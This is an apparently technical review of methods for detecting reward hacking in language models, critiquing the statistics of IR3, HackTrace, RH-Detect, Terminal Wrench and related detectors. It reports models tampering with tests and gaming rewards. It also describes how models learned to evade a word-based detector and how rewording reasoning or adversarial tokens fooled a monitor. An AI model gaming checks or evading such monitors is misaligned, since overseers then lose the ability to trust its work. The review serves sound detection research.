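The IR3 paper describes the remaining KL divergence of 0.0458 as minimal but doesn't give its unit, which can't be nats per response. If it were, Pinsker's inequality would limit the difference in any outcome's probability between the reference policy and the trained model to $\sqrt{0.0458/2}$, or about 15 percentage points. The reference policy would then win at least 35% of comparisons with the trained model, but it won 18%.

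A theorem from Monteiro Paes and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They prove that the reward gained by the optimal policy equals $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. With a divergence of about 0.05 each way, a gain of 2.40 would require a $\beta$ of about 26, but the PPO settings that Beigi and colleagues list for $\beta$ start at 0.1. The reported divergences are probably averages per token. Over a response of 200 tokens, 0.024 per token adds up to almost 5 nats, a substantial difference.

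The KL estimates are also imprecise. Their intervals are about as wide as the estimates, and for three of the five reward models the interval includes 0.0458, the reference policy's distance. Training another model on the original reward with a new random seed would be a useful additional control, because PPO doesn't produce the same model twice, so some of the remaining divergence would appear even with a perfect reconstruction. Beigi and colleagues don't report this control.

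Unlike the correlations and the reward gap, the retraining test can be used in a real audit, where the training reward is unknown. An auditor can train a new model on the inferred reward and compare its responses with those of the audited model.

### When retraining fails

Other studies have found that retraining can expose errors that accuracy doesn't. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) also infer a reward from pairs of responses, one from the trained model and one from the reference policy. Their method is Bayesian, so it gives a probability distribution over rewards, which narrows over five rounds of data. They used it on small language models trained with a toxicity classifier to avoid toxic text.

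When Bou and colleagues trained a new Llama-3.2-1B model with the reward from the first round, the model hacked it by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. Training with the rewards from rounds two to five led to coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training with the original classifier. Accuracy at identifying the trained model's response rose over the rounds. But in a separate comparison, single-round inference was 76.0% accurate and five-round inference was 75.2% accurate, although the single round gave a far wider distribution over rewards. If the single-round reward resembles the one that failed, an auditor could not have detected the problem from pairwise accuracy.

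In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons while a policy is being trained. They froze the finished reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. On a simulated running robot, training the first policy for more steps during reward learning improved that policy but made the new ones worse. They suggest that the better policy supplied too many examples of good running and too few of the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with.

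The test in *IR³* largely avoids this difficulty because the new model starts from the reference policy, which supplied four of every five responses used to infer the reward. Starting the new model from a different policy would make the test harder and more relevant to anyone who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere.

### Stronger optimisation and the meaning of "ground truth"

The retraining also used the original optimisation strength, so it can't show whether the inferred reward would still work under stronger optimisation. The effect of an error can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so an error that hardly affects the retraining test can dominate the behaviour of a model trained with a weaker penalty.

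Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agree less as optimisation gets stronger. They fitted 25 reward models of each size to the same data for a summarisation task, varying only the random seeds. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. But when they trained a policy on one of these models, the models' rankings of its responses diverged. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower between models pretrained with different seeds. The correlations in *IR³* could also fall if measured on a more heavily optimised policy.

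Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards with fresh random seeds. Extra training steps improved the results in the pandemic simulator, but performance in the glucose simulator got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

The original strength is the appropriate test for describing what the original training rewarded. But Beigi and colleagues also use the inferred reward to train models further. They remove or penalise the parts they associate with hacking, then optimise the rest, starting from the trained model. This can lead to behaviour that neither model showed in the data, and the inferred reward is least reliable for such behaviour.

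Finally, the "ground truth" in all these comparisons is itself a proxy, so a 50% win rate against the trained model may only mean that both models pad their answers equally. Even an accurate reconstruction may not show which rewarded behaviours are hacks, so Beigi and colleagues need labelled examples of hacking to identify them.

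## Hacking features: how they are selected and what they may really measure

Beigi and colleagues split an inferred reward into features and look for those that are unusually active on known hacks, to find out which parts of the reward encourage hacking. Most features that pass their threshold are unlikely to have done so by chance. They may not measure hacking, though, because known hacks can differ from ordinary responses in many other ways.

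### Splitting a reward into features

The last layer of the inferred reward network is linear. It takes a list of numbers $h$, the network's internal description of a prompt and response, and computes $w \cdot h + b$. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses $h$ as a few active features out of many. Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i$, which is zero for most responses and never negative. Adding up the directions in proportion to their activations approximates $h$, so the reward becomes a sum as well:

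$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c, \qquad \omega_i = w\cdot d_i.$$

If a feature for restating the question has a weight $\omega_i$ of 0.5 and an activation of 2, it adds 1 to the reward. The autoencoder's training penalises errors in the reward as well as in $h$, so the contributions should add up to nearly the right total.

The next step requires about 100 to 500 labelled hacks of the kind the auditor is looking for. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues compute the average contribution on these hacks, $\bar H_i$, and compare it with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the feature's contribution over the autoencoder's training data:

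$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The method classifies a feature as a hacking feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2. Without the comparison, it would also pick features such as general helpfulness, which raise the reward of good responses too.

This threshold is much stricter than the usual "two standard deviations" because $\sigma_i$ measures the spread of single responses, while $\bar H_i$ is an average over many. With 100 hacks, chance alone gives $H_i$ a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so a value of 2 is about 20 of those standard deviations.

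The strictness depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a feature is either off or on at a fixed strength, and is on in a share $q$ of ordinary responses and a share $s$ of hacks. Then

$$H_i = \frac{s - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

A feature that is on in 0.1% of ordinary responses passes if it is on in more than 6.4% of hacks, but one that is on in 10% of ordinary responses must be on in more than 70% of hacks. A feature that is on in 20% or more of ordinary responses cannot pass, even if every hack has it. The method could therefore miss padding if the trained model pads a large share of its answers and those answers are in the comparison data.

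At the other extreme, a feature that is active in fewer than one in 40,000 ordinary responses would pass if it appeared in one of 100 hacks, though the autoencoder's training discourages features this rare.

### Testing thousands of features

Beigi and colleagues support the threshold with what they call a permutation test. They typically draw 1,000 random sets of responses from the autoencoder's training data, each as large as the set of hacks, and compute $H_i$ for each set. The p-value is the share of random sets that score at least as high as the real hacks.

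When a test covers thousands of features, many get small p-values by chance. Beigi and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level, here 5%. It sorts the p-values of all $M$ features from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/M$. The first $k$ features count as significant.

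With 1,000 random sets, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001. The paper doesn't give the number of features, so we use 16,384 as an illustration, which is the number *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used for a different reward model. Beigi and colleagues report 22 hacking features for one type of hacking. If those were the only significant ones, the cut-off would be 0.05 × 22 / 16,384, or about 0.00007, so only features with a p-value of exactly zero could pass.

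A p-value of zero is a mistake, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If a feature has nothing to do with hacking, its real score is equally likely to take any rank among the $m$ random scores and itself. The probability that at most $b$ random scores match or beat it is therefore

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

With 1,000 random sets, a valid p-value can't be lower than 1/1,001, so none of the 22 features would pass. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes unrelated to the outcome, where about 30 would get a p-value of zero by chance and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. With 16,384 unrelated features, about 16 would get a p-value of zero.

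The features may still be genuine. If at least 328 features shared the minimum p-value of 1/1,001, all of them would pass the correction. This is quite possible, since with 100 hacks an $H_i$ of around 0.3 is often enough to beat all 1,000 random sets. The threshold of 2 would then reject nearly all the chance findings that remained. In their appendix, however, Beigi and colleagues define the final set without this threshold, which would let some chance findings through. Drawing about 15,000 random sets instead of 1,000 would settle the question and would take little extra computation, because the network has already scored the responses.

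*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls false discoveries without p-values. For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no extra information about the label. A classifier then receives both sets, and a feature counts as a discovery if its weight exceeds its copy's weight by more than a threshold. The number of copies that outweigh their originals by that much gives an estimate of how many discoveries are due to chance. Enkhbayar applied this to movie-review sentiment in a small language model and selected 129 of the 512 most active features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The guarantee assumes that the copies match the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar approximated that distribution as normal, which is questionable for features that are often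 exactly zero.

No such correction fixes the choice of comparison group. *IR³* tests whether the hacks look like a random sample of ordinary responses. These hacks have high proxy rewards by definition, and those that exploit a length bias are also long. A feature that responds to long answers, to a topic or to high quality would pass for reasons unrelated to hacking. A better test would pair each hack with a clean response to the same prompt, matched on reward and length, and then randomly swap the labels within pairs.

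The descriptions of the features have a similar weakness. Beigi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 100 passages that activated each feature most and asked it to summarise the pattern. The 22 features for length bias fell into four groups: elaboration (8), restatement (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and list-like padding (3). The 19 features for excessive refusal fell into three: refusal templates (7), hedging (7) and safety phrases (5). But all the passages came from the labelled hacks, so a feature that responds to every list would look like a padding feature if the only lists in those passages were padded.

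### How well the features detect hacks

To detect hacks, Beigi and colleagues sum the selected features' contributions and use the size of the sum as a score. They compare this score with the proxy reward and with a simple rule for each type of hacking, such as response length. The first three columns of numbers are AUROCs.

| Type of hacking | Proxy reward | Simple rule | Hacking features | AUPRC of hacking features |
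|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Length bias | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Excessive refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The abstract claims more than 90% precision for identifying hacking features, whereas the introduction claims the same precision for detecting hacked outputs. No precision figure in the tables matches either claim, and the paper doesn't give the share of hacks in the evaluation set.

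If the scores of hacks and clean cases are normally distributed with equal spread, each pair of AUROC and AUPRC values in the table implies that about a third of the cases were hacks. Under the same assumption, the detector could reach 90% precision at a threshold that catches between a quarter and a half of the hacks. The claim about outputs may therefore be true at such a threshold, but precision would be lower wherever hacks are rarer than in this set.

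The new detector also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled hacks of the same type, while the proxy reward and the simple rules used no labels. A classifier trained on the words of the same labelled responses would be a fairer baseline. If it also reached 0.88 for length bias, the reward reconstruction and the autoencoder would add nothing to detecting that hack, though they might still help explain or remove it.

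### The solution-completeness study

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoder features with simple text classifiers in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They studied good and bad reasoning instead of reward hacking, but they selected features in a similar way. They took 1,000 texts with a reward of at least 2 and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 from a public collection of reinforcement-learning outputs with rewards between −1 and 3. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

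Nagilla and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance to texts of its own class and $b$ its average distance to texts of the other class. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all texts. A score of 0 means no separation, and 1 means two tight, distant clusters. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the features that separated the classes individually and projected them onto a two-dimensional map.

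The second score is high partly because the researchers chose the features and measured the separation on the same texts. Selection alone can have a large effect. Suppose 16,384 features are independent, normally distributed noise, and an auditor has 100 hacks and 100 clean responses. If the auditor picks the 22 features whose averages are highest on the hacks relative to the clean responses, and adds them up, the sum separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.94. On new responses its AUROC is 0.5. (The threshold in *IR³* would reject these features, since their averages differ by only about half a standard deviation.)

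Nagilla and colleagues then checked what else could separate the good texts from the bad. They used a simple classifier with TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to rare ones.

| What the classifier sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases, cross-validated | 0.83–0.84 |
| Words and phrases, held-out texts | 0.75 |
| Words and phrases without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
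| Length, closed reasoning block and boxed answer | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Of the good texts, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. This difference alone gives an AUROC of 0.65. All the good texts closed the block reserved for reasoning, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good texts and 453 for bad ones. The features may therefore detect whether the model finished its solution rather than how well it reasoned.

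Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects solution completeness. Surface text is enough to distinguish the classes fairly well, but the evidence is weaker on which property of the text matters. The result for the three structural cues is very uncertain, and removing digits and answer formatting hardly affected the word-based classifier. Words can also reflect good reasoning, so a successful text classifier doesn't prove that the difference is superficial. Nagilla and colleagues report no AUROC for the selected features, so it is unknown whether the features contain anything beyond the text.

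Nagilla and colleagues also tried a generic autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text from the same model. Its silhouette was 0.012, and none of its features met the selection criterion. Even the 50 features that differed most between the classes reached only 0.02. The 0.79 therefore required an autoencoder trained on the same texts used to measure the separation. This control changes both the type of text and the filtering by reward. Training an autoencoder in the same way on unfiltered outputs would separate their effects, but they did not do this or test whether changing the features changes the model's reasoning.

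### Features that respond to a phrase

Testing on held-out data exposes chance findings, but a feature that responds to a superficial cue can still do well if the cue accompanies the behaviour there too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the cue from the behaviour. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active.

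For the remaining features, a language model guessed what each one responded to and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, often because they used openers such as "Let's break down". Others were paraphrases of reasoning that hardly activated it. None of the 248 features tested this way passed. The test is strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Without a known genuine feature to try the test on, it is uncertain whether any feature could pass.

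A simplified model in the same paper suggests why sparse features favour cues. Sparse coding shrinks every component of an activation by a fixed amount and removes any component smaller than that. If the amount is 1, a cue of size 3 along a single direction shrinks to size 2. A behaviour of size 6 spread randomly over 100 directions has components of about 0.6 each, and about 90% of them are removed, even though the behaviour is twice as large as the cue. The researchers prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the largest activations, the type used in *IR³*.

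A model can tamper with a test in many ways but may announce it with the same few phrases, so a feature for test tampering could easily be a feature for those phrases. An auditor could check this by inserting the phrases into honest transcripts and rewording the dishonest ones. With excessive refusal, the refusal phrases are much of the problem, but they are appropriate when a request is harmful. A refusal feature should therefore also be tested on harmful requests, where a high score would be a false alarm.

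### Changing a feature to see what happens

An auditor who wants to remove hacking also needs to know what a feature does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ask whether statistics such as correlations and differences in class averages can predict the effect of an intervention. In general these statistics can't, because ordinary prompts vary a model's activations only in some directions, and an intervention may push them in another. Two models can therefore behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

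Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested interventions on another 1,755, using four combinations of language model and autoencoder. When they set single features to zero, a linear probe fitted to the observed data predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 17% to 35% of cases. A prediction based on the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive its output is to small changes in activation, was correct in 91% to 97%. The probe did worse than a coin toss, perhaps because it used only the last word position and so predicted no effect for features active elsewhere.

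In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to continue "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the strongest statistical association hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it is only an illustration.

The linear structure of *IR³* avoids part of this problem. Setting a feature to zero changes the decomposed reward by exactly that feature's contribution, so the auditor can predict the effect on the reward without an experiment. But the features belong to the auditor's reconstructed reward network, and the audited model may not contain similar features.

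Beigi and colleagues provide indirect evidence by training the audited model further with a reward that penalises the selected features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The method also did better than a plain length penalty on all six measures they report. They don't report the effect of penalising an equal number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the selection.

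### Controls in two other feature-based detectors

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison with random features. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, and defined a hack as a wrong step that gets a high score. They trained autoencoders on the reward model's activations and selected features whose averages differed between hacks and all other steps, with a t-statistic above 4 or below −4.

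They report no correction for multiple testing, but the threshold is fairly strict. If the steps were independent and an autoencoder had 32,768 features, about two features would pass by chance. The comparison group is a greater concern because it includes both correct steps and low-scoring wrong steps, so a feature could stand out because it tracks errors or because it tracks high scores. Comparing hacks with correct steps that have equally high scores would rule out high scores as the explanation.

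Changing the selected features lowered the scores of hacks by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the scores of normal steps. Changing random features had almost no effect on either. Using the adjusted scores to select solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The features evidently influence the reward model, but a drop of 0.04 is small given that the paper's example of a wrong step scores 0.973. Song and colleagues don't compare their features with a text classifier, so the features could represent surface properties such as step length.

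Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained a classifier to tell from autoencoder features which copy had written a response. The labels record which copy wrote each response, not whether the response contains reward hacking, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the topics or style of the two training sets.

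The test was harder because it used copies the classifier had never seen, trained on mixtures of the two sets. Wilhelm and colleagues compared the classifier's output with GPT-4o's labels for the answers. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was between 0.76 and 0.95. These scores are hard to interpret without the share of hacks, since a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.89 if 80% of the answers are hacks. The mixtures also combine the same two sources, so a classifier that detects their style would still do well. The researchers did not run a text baseline or an intervention.

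### Two newer detectors

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels the behaviour itself. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, using prompts that permitted shortcuts such as editing the tests. A stronger language model judged the final files of most attempts. The detectors use Qwen3-8B's activations during code writing directly, without an autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues tested them on new problems and computed AUROC separately for each problem, so a detector could not score higher by recognising which problems invite cheating.

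| Detector | All problems | Tests can be edited | Tests can't be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases (TF-IDF) | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| CodeBERT, a small language model for code | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| 22 simple properties of the final code and tests | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and simple properties | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

A baseline using 22 simple properties of the code does almost as well as activations, so the activations' score of 0.987 is not strong evidence on its own for reading activations. The judge that supplied the labels had seen many of these properties, which may inflate the baseline's score. Activations are clearly better when the model can't edit the tests, and they are available before the code is finished.

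The difference between detectors grew when Jiang and colleagues used them as penalties in reinforcement learning. Within 240 steps, the model learned to evade the word-based detector, whose AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The activation-based detector, which wasn't used in that training run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. A penalty based on the 22 simple properties also remained effective for 240 steps, so activation-based detectors aren't the only ones that can resist evasion.

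The labels also affect what a detector learns. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to flag only shortcuts that fooled the visible tests, so failed attempts counted as clean examples. On problems with editable tests, most of these detectors ranked attempted shortcuts below honest work, and AUROCs ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a detector before the model had begun to hack. Another language model wrote synthetic transcripts of three kinds: using an exploit, considering an exploit but solving the problem honestly, and solving it without considering one. The second kind trains the detector to distinguish mentioning an exploit from using it. They ran the transcripts through GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely hacked, and trained the detector on its activations. They then applied the detector,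 unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

On 553 responses, the detector flagged every hack and also flagged 14 responses labelled clean. In ten of those 14, a judge model had found passages related to hacking. One response contained a decision to use an exploit but ended before giving any code. For single tokens, the AUROC was 0.995, but the researchers excluded passages that merely considered hacking, which are probably the hardest cases. The response labels came from fixed rules that check the final code for known exploits, so the rules would score perfectly on this test. Unlike the rules, the detector can find the decision to hack in the reasoning, before any code exists.

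Ustaomeroglu and Qu also pushed the model's activations in the direction that lowers the detector's score. The rate of detected hacking fell from 37.5% to 0%, and the model kept all its honest, passing solutions, though more responses ended without an answer.

The table compares the controls that the five detectors underwent.

| Detector | Contrast used to build it | Test on new material | Comparison with surface features | Intervention |
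|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Known hacks and typical responses | Evaluation set with unknown share of hacks | Simple rules such as length | Penalty on the selected features |
| Song and colleagues | Wrong, high-scoring steps and all other steps | Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks | None | Changes to selected and random features |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Outputs of two fine-tuned models | Models trained on new mixtures | None | None |
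| Jiang and colleagues | Judged shortcuts and other attempts | New problems | Words, code properties and CodeBERT | Penalty on the detector's score |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Synthetic hacks and honest solutions | Later version of the model | Other detectors that read the same activations | Steering during generation |

A detector can pass all these controls and still miss a new kind of hack. When Jiang and colleagues left certain types of shortcut out of the training data, their detectors still had an AUROC of 0.99 for shortcuts in the solution code, but only 0.76 to 0.82 for test tampering. In a different programming environment, one version of the activation-based detector reached 0.917 and another only 0.634, although the second had scored higher in cross-validation on the original data.

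## Detector benchmarks: how the choice of examples changes the score

A detector's score on a benchmark depends on which hacks and which clean cases the benchmark contains. Researchers get hacks by instructing an agent to cheat, asking a language model to write a fictional transcript, inserting a hack into an honest transcript, or searching for hacks that agents committed unprompted. Each method leaves its own traces in the examples, and a detector that responds to those traces can score well on the benchmark but be of little use elsewhere.

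### Six detectors on six sources

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, converted eleven public datasets with 92,761 rows to a common format. Their main test of detectors uses six of them and has 5,021 units, about half of which are hacks. Each unit is a prompt with either a single response or an agent's full transcript. Six inexpensive language models, with no training for the task, gave each unit a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a flag.

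| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC per source | False-positive rate | Accuracy, tool-use sources | Accuracy, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five sources) | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% | n/a | n/a |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
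| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The tool-use sources are MALT, a collection of agent runs from METR, and TRACE, a set of simulated coding sessions. Both contain long transcripts in which an agent runs commands and reads the results. Apart from GPT-5 Nano, every detector tested on all six sources was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four.

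Most of the drop comes from missed hacks, with recall falling by 25 to 28 points for these four detectors. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, the published figures imply a fall from about 94% to about 70%. Quan and colleagues caution that the two groups of sources also differ in length, task, type of hack and labelling method, so the comparison can't show that tool use is the cause. The gap might also be larger with all the data, because they excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens. All 153 of these came from MALT, which lost over a quarter of its transcripts.

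Scores by type of hack have a similar problem. The four detectors were 98% to nearly 100% accurate on reward tampering, but all 334 examples come from one arithmetic game in which the agent can rewrite the program that checks its answer. A transcript counts as a hack if a particular line of that program is missing. Near-perfect accuracy on this game is weak evidence about subtler forms of tampering.

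### How pooling sources changes AUROC

The first two columns of the table differ because pooled AUROC also compares hacks from one source with clean cases from another. Let $h_i$ be the share of all hacks that come from source $i$, $c_j$ the share of all clean cases that come from source $j$, and $A_{ij}$ the probability that a random hack from source $i$ gets a higher score than a random clean case from source $j$. Then

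$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \sum_i \sum_j h_i\, c_j\, A_{ij}.$$

Only the terms with $i = j$ are single-source AUROCs, and in the test by Quan and colleagues they cover about 29% of the hack–clean pairs. Pairs within MALT and pairs within TRACE together make up less than 2%, so the pooled score would hardly change if a detector ranked the transcripts within either source at random.

Pooling examples from different sources can lower AUROC. Suppose two sources each have five hacks and five clean cases. In the first source, the clean cases score 10 and the hacks 30. In the second, the clean cases score 50 and the hacks 70. AUROC is 1 within each source, but pooled AUROC is 0.75 because hacks from the first source score below clean cases from the second, which puts a quarter of all hack-clean pairs in the wrong order. Subtracting 40 from every score in the second source would raise pooled AUROC to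 1 and leave the AUROC within each source unchanged.

Pooling can also raise AUROC. Suppose the first source has nine hacks and one clean case, all scored 70, and the second has one hack and nine clean cases, all scored 10. The detector can't separate hacks from clean cases within either source, so both AUROCs are 0.5. Of the 100 pooled pairs, 81 match a hack from the first source with a clean case from the second and are in the right order, 18 are ties that count half, and one is in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

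The second example depends on sources with very different shares of hacks, but hacks make up between 46% and 52% of each of the six sources here. Pooling balanced sources can still raise the score, though by less. If every case in one source scores 50, and another source has clean cases at 10 and hacks at 90, the average AUROC is 0.75 but the pooled AUROC is 0.875. A similar effect may have raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's pooled score. The largest sources may also have been the easiest for it, and they count for more in the pooled score.

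GPT-5 Nano fits the first example. Quan and colleagues' figures imply that it flagged about 7% of clean cases in the tool-use sources and about 42% in the others. Clean cases therefore scored much higher outside the tool-use sources, which lowers pooled AUROC. The lower false-positive rate on tool-use transcripts also explains why this detector was *more* accurate on them.

In the data from Jiang and colleagues, pooling across programming problems raised one detector's AUROC and lowered another's. When they counted only shortcuts that passed the visible tests, three problems supplied 80% of the cases. When trained on this label, CodeBERT had a pooled AUROC of 0.929 but averaged 0.737 within problems. The word-based detector trained on all attempted shortcuts had a pooled AUROC of 0.878 but averaged 0.946 within problems.

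The average per-source AUROC gives a collection of 100 units the same weight as one of 2,046. It also ignores whether one threshold suits all sources, which matters to a team that will apply a single threshold. Pooled AUROC is affected by such mismatches but can't show which source causes the problem, so recall and the false-positive rate for each source, at the threshold the team will use, are more informative.

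### Familiar sources and new ones

Quan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to classify the units. On new prompts from sources also in the training data, its AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.997. They repeated the training six times, leaving out a different source each time and testing only on that source. The average AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.895, and on School of Reward Hacks, the largest source, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

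The near-perfect score on familiar sources probably reflects templates, formatting and labelling habits as well as hacking. Withholding a whole source is a better test for a developer whose agents will produce transcripts unlike any in the training data, though it is imperfect because two sources can share such habits. Training also made some errors more confident. The average negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, more than doubled on withheld sources, from 0.55 to 1.37.

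The format of the transcript also affects the score, and the effect varies by detector. Removing the agent's reasoning raised the AUROC of untrained Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. It lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set of 800 units and made no difference to GPT-5 Nano's. A benchmark score therefore applies to a detector used with a particular input format.

### Hacks made to order in Terminal Wrench

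In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected hacks by instructing agents to look for ways to pass a task's check without solving the task as intended. They appended this instruction to the prompts of 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which an agent works at a command line and a test program checks the result. After more than 40,000 trial runs, they selected 395 promising tasks for further attempts, of which 331 proved hackable. They collected 3,632 transcripts of hacks by three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4). The clean cases are 2,352 successful runs by agents that never received the instruction.

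In this design, the instruction predicts the label perfectly. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, reached an AUROC of about 0.97 from the agent's first two actions in the uncleaned transcripts. A classifier this simple has probably learned to recognise the instruction and the agent's references to it.

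Bercovich and colleagues therefore also prepared two cleaned versions of each hack. For the sanitized version, a language model rewrote the agent's text to remove explicit mentions of hacking but kept the technical actions. The stripped version contains only the agent's commands and their results. GPT-5.4 then scored every transcript for suspiciousness.

| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
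|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.968 | 82% |
| Sanitized | 0.947 | 62% |
| Stripped | 0.917 | 44% |

AUROC falls by only 0.05 from the first row to the last, but recall at a 5% false-positive rate falls by nearly half. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that are impractical because they would flag too many clean cases.

The average score of the clean cases is 0.1777 in all three comparisons, so it appears that only the hacks had their commentary removed. The last row therefore may not describe a monitor that never sees any agent's commentary. Clean transcripts without commentary might look more suspicious, because the agent no longer explains why it opened a test file, or they might look less suspicious. Finding out would require removing the commentary from both groups.

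### What the cleaning left behind

Belenky and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the sanitized hacks for statements in which the agent revealed that it had received an adversarial assignment, such as calling itself an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". The model flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 transcripts (34.3%). The true share may be lower, because the researchers tuned the filter to remove too many transcripts rather than too few and did not check a random sample by hand. They discarded the flagged transcripts and built their detector with the rest.

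The detector is a network with 14 million parameters, trained on a laptop in 15 hours. It converts each transcript into 128 numbers, and a logistic regression uses them to predict hacking. During training, the network learns to place two transcripts close together if they match on three facts: whether the environment gave a reward, whether the agent hacked, and whether it had been instructed to hack. The third fact is a questionable choice because training on it favors detecting traces of the instruction, which the cleaning was meant to remove.

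On 690 transcripts from tasks not in the training data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.947 and a recall of 83% at a 5% false-positive rate. Most of this performance depended on the agent's own words.

| What the detector reads | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.947 | 83% |
| Agent's text removed for the test only | 0.621 | 9% |
| Agent's text removed for training and test | 0.763 | 23% |

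The second row overstates the importance of the text, since the network was trained only on transcripts that included it. The third row is a fairer measure of what a small network can learn from commands and their results. It doesn't show how much evidence the commands contain, because a stronger model may find more in them. GPT-5.4's AUROC of 0.917 on stripped hacks suggests this, although the clean cases in that test apparently kept their text.

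A detector that depends on wording is also easy to mislead. When Claude Haiku rewrote the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, without changing the commands, seven escaped detection. Belenky and colleagues also used an automated search to build short artificial token sequences. In one of these, changing a single token raised the predicted probability of hacking from 0.3% to 88%.

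### Agents that received the instruction but did not hack

Terminal Wrench also contains runs in which an agent was instructed to hack but did not succeed. These are useful as clean cases because a detector that only recognises the instruction would rank them as high as the hacks.

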